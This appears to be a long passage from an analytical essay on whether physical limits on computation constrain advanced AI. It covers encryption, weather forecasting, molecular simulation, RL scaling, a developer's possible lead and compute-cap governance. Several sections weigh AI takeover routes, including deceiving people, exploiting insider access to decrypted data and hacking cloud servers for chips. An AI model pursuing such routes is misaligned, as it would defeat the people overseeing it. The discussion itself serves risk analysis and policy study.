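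Goldberg (2001), in *septillion operations per second*, objected that reversible computing avoids this limit. He is right in principle, and key search suits Charles Bennett's method. The machine runs the cipher with a trial key, records whether the result matches, and runs the cipher backwards to clear its memory. But real reversible machines still lose some energy. Even with Ralph Merkle's mechanical gates and only one operation per key, a 256-bit search would take 4.5 × 10^51 joules, about 40 million times the Sun's lifetime output. Running the gates more slowly would reduce the loss, but the search would need more machines or more time.

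Quantum computers can use Grover's algorithm, which finds a key in roughly the square root of the usual number of tries. A 128-bit key would take 2^64 steps and a 256-bit key 2^128, and the steps have to run one after another. At a billion steps a second, which would be extremely fast for a quantum computer, the 128-bit search would take about 580 years. A million machines would speed it up only a thousandfold, to seven months. The 256-bit search would take one machine about 10^22 years, so Schneier is right that a quantum computer could not break a 256-bit key this way. Older public-key encryption is more vulnerable, because another quantum algorithm exploits its mathematical structure.

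Attackers rarely need to try every key. The German army's Enigma machine had about 1.6 × 10^20 possible settings, equivalent to a 67-bit key. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park guessed a few words of a message, and their machines then only had to test about a million rotor positions. Today's ciphers have no known flaw that large, but the people who use them make mistakes. A reader of Schneier's blog who had run usability tests found it nearly impossible to get ordinary users to supply a passphrase as strong as a 256-bit key. Another reader pointed out that an attacker can persuade someone to reveal a password, or can record it as they type.

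### Forecasting chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every two days, which is a reasonable figure for large weather patterns, then

error after t days = initial error × 2^(t/2).

Forecasting one day further ahead with the same accuracy requires reducing the initial error by a factor of 1.4, so measurements a thousand times more precise would add only 20 days.

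The computation grows even faster. Weather models divide the atmosphere into cells. Halving the cells' width in all three dimensions makes eight times as many cells and requires time steps half as long, so the computation grows 16-fold. If this halves the initial error, it adds two days to the forecast, so each extra day multiplies the computation by four. Improving present chips by the 6.5 orders of magnitude that separate them from Forethought's Landauer-based figure would then add about 11 days. Forecasting an extra month ahead would take 10^18 times as much computation.

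Real weather is harder to predict than this simple model implies, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms double within hours and then spread to larger ones. Each refinement therefore adds less forecast time than the last. Meteorologists generally put the limit for predicting day-to-day weather at around two weeks. Better software doesn't remove this limit. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a neural network from 2023, makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, but it still depends on imperfect measurements of today's atmosphere.

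*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that unpredictability also limits what a superintelligence could do. Even an AI a thousand times smarter than people would not know the full state of the world, so its plans would soon go wrong. The essay calls this its "most hand-wavy" argument, and it is too pessimistic in putting the limit for weather forecasts at three days, since weather services make useful forecasts for about a week. But the general point is sound, and more computation can't replace missing measurements.

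Most projects don't need long-range forecasts, because people can watch what happens and change their plans. The crews of the first atomic attack, for example, waited for bad weather to clear. An AI's opponents would face the same unpredictability, and an AI that reacts faster than they do could get by with shorter forecasts. The essay predicts that AI will reach the level of a very intelligent person who remembers all human knowledge. Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs no smarter than that could take over.

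### Simulating molecules exactly

Chemists could in principle predict how any molecule behaves by solving the equations of quantum mechanics. The difficulty is that electrons influence each other. An exact calculation for a given set of orbitals, the states that electrons can occupy, needs a number for every way of distributing the electrons among them. With n electrons in n orbitals, half of the electrons spinning each way, the count is

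(number of ways to choose n/2 orbitals from n)².

For 20 electrons this gives 3 × 10^10 numbers, which a large computer can store. For 50 it gives 1.6 × 10^28, and for 100 it gives 10^58, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Erasing one bit for each of those 10^58 numbers would take all the energy the Sun emits in 2,400 years. Many drug molecules have more than 100 electrons.

Chemists therefore use approximations. Density functional theory works with the overall density of electrons instead of every possible arrangement. The computation it needs grows roughly with the cube of the molecule's size, so doubling the size takes about eight times as much. With coupled cluster, a more accurate method, doubling the size takes about 128 times as much. Neural networks trained on the results of such calculations need far less computation than either method. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system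 for predicting the shapes of proteins, mostly avoids the quantum calculation by learning from shapes that laboratories have already measured.

These shortcuts can fail when electrons influence each other strongly, as they do in some superconductors and metal-containing enzymes. Even a small error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole in a reaction's energy barrier changes its predicted speed tenfold at room temperature. A neural network trained on inaccurate calculations will usually reproduce their errors.

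Researchers can often measure the answer in a laboratory instead, since a real molecule follows the exact equations whether or not anyone solves them. Exact simulation would be most valuable for things that nobody can yet make and test, such as Merkle's molecular machines. But these are stiff carbon structures, which are among the easier cases for approximate methods. A large, reliable quantum computer could also simulate many molecules without storing every number separately, because its quantum state would represent them.

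### Ord's calculation for reinforcement learning

Some abilities look as if they would take an impossible amount of energy only because the method for producing them is poor. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and developers adjust it to make successful behaviour more likely. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, from October 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated that RL training had already grown about a millionfold, which had at most doubled the total cost of training because RL started from almost nothing. He calculated that another millionfold increase would take five years' worth of the world's electricity.

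Ord started with two charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, o1, on a mathematics competition:

1. Letting the model use 100 times as much computation to answer raised its score from about 20 to 80 per cent.
2. Giving it 100 times as much RL training raised its score only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much.
3. Other researchers had estimated that 1,000 times as much computation for answering is worth about the same as 100 times as much training before RL, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude, that step takes a millionfold increase in RL.

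xAI had trained its Grok 4 model on 200,000 chips, with RL apparently using about as much computation as the earlier training. A million times as much would require a million data centres of that size, or five for every chip in the original.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 GWh. A million times that is 310,000 TWh, about ten years of world electricity generation, so Ord's figure is about right and may even be low. But much of that energy use is due to the inefficiency of present chips. At the CMOS ceiling for 16-bit arithmetic, about 200 times the H100's efficiency, the same training would take roughly 1,500 TWh, or 5 per cent of a year's generation.

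Ord attributes the poor return to a lack of feedback. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, he considers tasks where a model writes a million tokens and then receives only a pass or fail. That is at most one bit of information, whereas ordinary training on text provides feedback on every token.

### What later results say about it

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's estimate depends on a few points read off charts, and that better algorithms make RL more effective. It cites *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), whose method gained more than twice as much as a common alternative from each tenfold increase in computation. If the same improvement applied to Ord's estimate, the millionfold increase would shrink to a thousandfold. That would take 310 TWh on Grok 4's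 hardware, about 1 per cent of the world's yearly electricity. The comparison is loose because the 2025 paper's experiments were much smaller than OpenAI's.

Khatri and colleagues also found that returns eventually level off. They describe the gain in a model's success rate as

gain = maximum gain × 1/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the computation used for RL, C_mid is the amount that produces half the maximum gain, and B measures how steeply performance rises. If B is 1, reaching 90 per cent of the maximum gain takes 9 times C_mid, and reaching 99 per cent takes 99 times. More computation can't raise the ceiling, but a better method can. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the highest achievable success rate from 52 to 61 per cent.

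Companies have since reported further gains from RL. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) describes a coding model that received 20 times as much RL as its predecessor. The RL used more computation than the model's original training, and the model kept improving on Cursor's own benchmark. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) and Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) report steady gains over long RL runs. Meta's gains carried over to tasks the model hadn't been trained on.

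These results are consistent with Ord's argument. In the November 2025 revision of *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he expected "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times as much RL, and Cursor's twentyfold increase is within that range. Meta and Microsoft both describe their gains as log-linear, which means that each equal improvement requires multiplying the computation by the same factor, as Ord assumed.

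Meta's results weaken his claim that the gains mostly come from longer answers. When Meta penalised long reasoning, its model learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

Nobody can safely extend any of these curves by six orders of magnitude. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that the training data and the type of task affect how well a fitted curve predicts later training. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no scaling law holds for every RL environment.

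A millionfold increase is out of reach for now. Epoch AI expects the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. Over 100 days that is 10 to 38 TWh, or 31 to 124 times the energy used to train Grok 4. Developers who want more than that will need better methods. People learn to run long projects after practising only a few, which shows that better methods exist.

### When a substitute may not be enough

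The best argument that a takeover would need the hard versions of these tasks is that defenders can block the easy ones. If defenders use AI to find and fix the flaws in their software, an attacker may be left facing encryption that nobody can break. The attacker may also get only one chance, so it would have to predict how people would react without first testing its plan in the real world.

The main obstacle to practice might be inaccurate simulation rather than computation. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters made a million practice attempts of a billion tokens each. Producing the tokens would take 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and learning from them would bring the total to about 8 × 10^26, less than twice the 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run considered earlier. But the practice would be useful only if the simulated governments and companies behaved like real ones, and nobody knows how to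 simulate those accurately.

This argument gives good reason to doubt that an AI could be confident of success, but weaker reason to think that it could not succeed, because the defenders have to block every easy route, including those that depend on deceiving people. Encryption also gives little protection against an AI that already works inside an organisation, because a company that asks an AI to read its messages and run its computers has to give it access to the decrypted data.

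## What the physical ceilings still decide

If takeover, automated research and economic dominance all need far less computation than physics allows, the physical limits won't prevent any of them. The limits still affect how far AI can improve afterwards, how far ahead one developer can get, and whether governments can enforce a cap on computing power.

### How far growth can continue

Forethought considers three ways AI could speed up its own development. In the first, AI improves only its software. In the second, it also designs better chips, and in the third, it also builds more chips and the power supply for them. Forethought adds up the room for improvement in each case, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute.

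The last column of the table uses lower estimates. It allows 10 orders of magnitude for software because present training runs are smaller than Forethought assumed. It allows 3 for chips because real circuits need more energy than the Landauer limit, and 4.5 for chip production on Earth because AI already uses a larger share of the world's electricity than it did in early 2025.

| What improves | Forethought's total | Total with lower estimates |
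|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 10 |
| Software and chip design | 18 | 13 |
| Software, chip design and production, with energy captured on Earth | 23 | 17.5 |
| The same, with all the Sun's energy | 32 | 26.5 |

Adding orders of magnitude means multiplying the gains, so Forethought's 23 stands for 10^12 × 10^6 × 10^5. This is correct only if the gains are independent, so that a software improvement gives the same multiple on any chip and in any number of data centres. They may not be, because software written for today's chips could run badly on the most energy-efficient ones, which might be slow and highly parallel. Some gains could also be counted under both software and chips, such as the extra FLOP per joule that chips can do when software tolerates 4-bit numbers. The total could also be too low, since building more chips could increase the gains from algorithms that help only at large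 scale.

A gain of 23 orders of magnitude doesn't mean 10^23 times as many minds, because Forethought's software figure also measures how efficiently an AI learns. The compute needed to run an AI may fall much less. If it fell by 12 orders of magnitude from 10^15 FLOP/s, a human-level mind would need only 1,000 FLOP/s. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* puts the Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, at 25 times that speed, but argues that its memory couldn't even hold an ordinary vocabulary.

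The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 amount to 40 million brain-equivalents. Hardware gains alone would still raise that to 4 × 10^18, or half a billion for every person alive, if chip design and production improved by the 11 orders of magnitude Forethought estimates.

These totals are a poor guide to the speed of progress. At the recent pace of roughly one order of magnitude a year, Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude for software would take about 12 years. AI researchers might make those gains much faster, but the gains from production could come only as fast as robots and people built factories. Forethought notes that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reached any physical limit.

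### Does an efficient brain mean a slow takeoff?

In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell claims that the brain is close to the limits for conventional hardware, and argues that AI will therefore advance more slowly once it matches the brain. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes the claim about the brain. Cannell reasons that if the brain were six orders of magnitude from the limit, chips could improve by about that much after AI matched it. This would take perhaps two decades at the usual pace, but an intelligence explosion could compress it into much less time. If the brain is already near the limit, engineers will use up most of the possible improvement just by matching it. Cannell repeated the argument in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, where he concluded that AI would have little or no room to keep improving itself.

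Steven Byrnes replied in the comments on *Brain Efficiency* that a fast takeoff doesn't need better chips. The first human-level AI could be far less efficient than a brain, since people are willing to run programs on banks of chips that draw hundreds of kilowatts. It could then improve through better code, more training or more existing chips, which its developers might buy or the AI might obtain by hacking into cloud servers. He left out new chips because they take longer to develop and make than a "hard takeoff" would last, which usually means days, weeks or at most months.

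Cannell agrees that AI developers mainly lack knowledge of the right algorithms. He estimates that people who knew the brain's remaining secrets could train a brain-sized model in about a month on about 1,000 graphics chips, for about $1 million. But he doubts that anyone will find software much better than the brain's, partly because evolution came close to the optimum on other measures of efficiency.

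Byrnes finds this unconvincing because neurons are slow. They fire at most about 1,000 times a second, so evolution could not have used a method of recognising images that takes 1,000 steps in a row. He compares this to a programmer who must calculate a sine within two clock cycles and so has to store a huge table of answers. With 200 cycles, the programmer could calculate it without a table. Computer chips run about a million times faster than neurons, so they might use methods that the brain can't. Cannell answers that parallel methods usually save energy, because they avoid fetching data from distant memory.

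Even if Cannell is right about hardware, his argument removes at most 6 of Forethought's 23 orders of magnitude. If he is also right about software, today's AI still learns about 3 to 5 orders of magnitude less efficiently than a person. A developer that reached the human level by brute force and then discovered how the brain learns could gain a factor of 1,000 or more without new chips. Cannell's view makes a huge leap beyond the human level less likely, but it allows a very fast rise to that level.

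### How large a lead can become

Suppose two developers follow the same path, with one three months behind the other. Each developer's effective compute grows tenfold a year until the developer automates its research, then tenfold a month. The table shows how many times more effective compute the leader has than the follower, starting from the month the leader automates its research. In one case, effective compute can still grow by 12 orders of magnitude from that point, and in the other by only one.

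| Months since the leader automated | Lead with 12 orders of headroom | Lead with 1 order of headroom |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 15 times | 15 times |
| 3 | 1,000 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 1,000 times | none |
| 12 | 1,000 times | none |
| 15 | none | none |

With little headroom, the leader reaches the ceiling after a month and the follower catches up three months later. More headroom turns the same three-month head start into a thousandfold lead that lasts for nine months. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling adds 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, a tenfold lead is about 15 points, almost the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and a thousandfold lead is about 45 points.

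The difference is far greater if growth keeps accelerating. Suppose the first tenfold gain after automation takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The leader completes all 12 gains in just under six months. By that point the follower has completed only one, so the leader is 10^11 times ahead. If there is room for only one tenfold gain, the lead never exceeds a factor of ten.

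In both examples the follower catches up eventually, but only because it has as many chips as the leader and nobody stops it. With a tenth of the chips, it would still be behind by a factor of ten after both had perfected their software. A leader could also use a temporary advantage to sabotage its rival or buy up the chip supply. But a follower that stole the leader's software could skip most of the wait.

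A three-month gap is plausible. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A tenfold gain every month would compound to a millionfold gain over six months.

### Caps on computing power

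Scher and colleagues work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be made safe. Their proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, could last for decades. It has these limits:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
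- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The ban applies well below the level of today's best models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and hopes that somebody would notice such a long run. MIRI admits that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence, so the agreement would be a gamble that 10^24 is not enough.

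Other proposals would allow much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for verifying or limiting AI development. Four of them specify thresholds, with bans starting between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. One of these four would also ban computers faster than 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 brain-equivalents), and another would ban those faster than 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 brain-equivalents). The higher limit comes from Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which would let an international agency lower the cap as algorithms improve.

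Critics such as Sara Hooker object that FLOP are an imperfect guide to danger. Better data can make a small model more capable than a large one, and a model can gain abilities after its main training or by using more computation to answer. MIRI accepts these points but prefers FLOP because regulators can estimate them before a training run starts. Regulators can test a model's abilities only once it exists, which may be too late.

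A cap on training also does little to stop people from running a model that already exists. Sixteen H100s supply about 32 brain-equivalents at 8-bit precision, so a group could run several dangerous AIs without exceeding the limit. Scher and colleagues therefore want development to stop before anyone trains such an AI. Afterwards, governments would have to control how people use chips as well as how they train models, which would be far more intrusive.

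### How quickly a cap would weaken

If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, a model that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today would fit under the 10^24 cap in less than six years. Sudden advances would shorten this. The transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, as much as nearly two years of ordinary progress would.

Home computers would become a concern even sooner. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement says that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so 16 H100s match 48 to 160 PCs. In about four years, at the same rate of improvement, a single PC could do what 16 H100s do now. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

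Better chips would weaken the cap too. A 450-watt graphics card as efficient as Nvidia's Rubin would do 8-bit arithmetic about as fast as two H100s. If efficiency kept rising by 40 per cent a year, a 450-watt card would pass the 16-chip limit in six or seven years, and at the CMOS ceiling it would equal 270 H100s. The high ceiling so makes a cap harder to enforce, although governments could restrict advanced chips more easily than new algorithms because few companies make the chips.

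Developers might also split a large training run across many small sites. To prevent this, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* extends the limit to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each.

### If one gaming card is enough

Byrnes thinks the cap could fail completely. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he says one RTX 4090 can probably run a human-level AI. If so, he writes, the technology will be "abundant and ungovernable" barring extraordinary measures such as totalitarian surveillance. In *Foom & Doom 1*, from June 2025, he guesses that one such card could also train the AI from scratch. Tens of thousands of people or groups around the world could then build a superintelligence, and he thinks knowing where the large data centres are would help governments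 only marginally.

An RTX 4090 running at full speed for a year performs about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Even MIRI's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP is almost four times higher, so if Byrnes's guess is right, someone could train a human-level AI at home without breaking the agreement's limits on computation or having to tell anyone. If training instead took as much computation as he estimates for 20 years of human experience, the developer would need permission. But the two dozen cards needed to finish in a year would together be only about as fast as two H100s.

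Byrnes's prediction depends on a method that nobody has discovered. He believes that language models will never become superintelligent and that researchers will find a more brain-like method that needs far less computation. He thinks the first human-level AI may not need a giant cluster, because researchers run far more experiments on small computers than on large ones. If he is wrong and superintelligence comes from larger language models, it will need many specialised chips at first, and a cap could delay it for years.

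Scher and colleagues also expect that a different method would probably need much less computation, and they admit that their proposed agreement would fail if such a method worked. They therefore want to ban research towards superintelligence as well as large training runs. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and propose monitoring them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only permitted algorithms. Byrnes thinks government regulation of people who experiment with small models and publish the results is too unlikely to be worth discussing.

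If a research ban failed and home computers were powerful enough, a cap would have to cover them too. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* suggests setting the limit at least a thousand times below the level considered dangerous, because people can connect small machines into a large one. By its rough estimate, desktop computers would then have to be substantially slower than a Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap hobby computer that performs 13.5 billion FLOP/s, about one six-thousandth of an RTX 4090's speed. Governments would have to stop the production of powerful chips and remove the existing ones, which the essay warns might simply create a black market.
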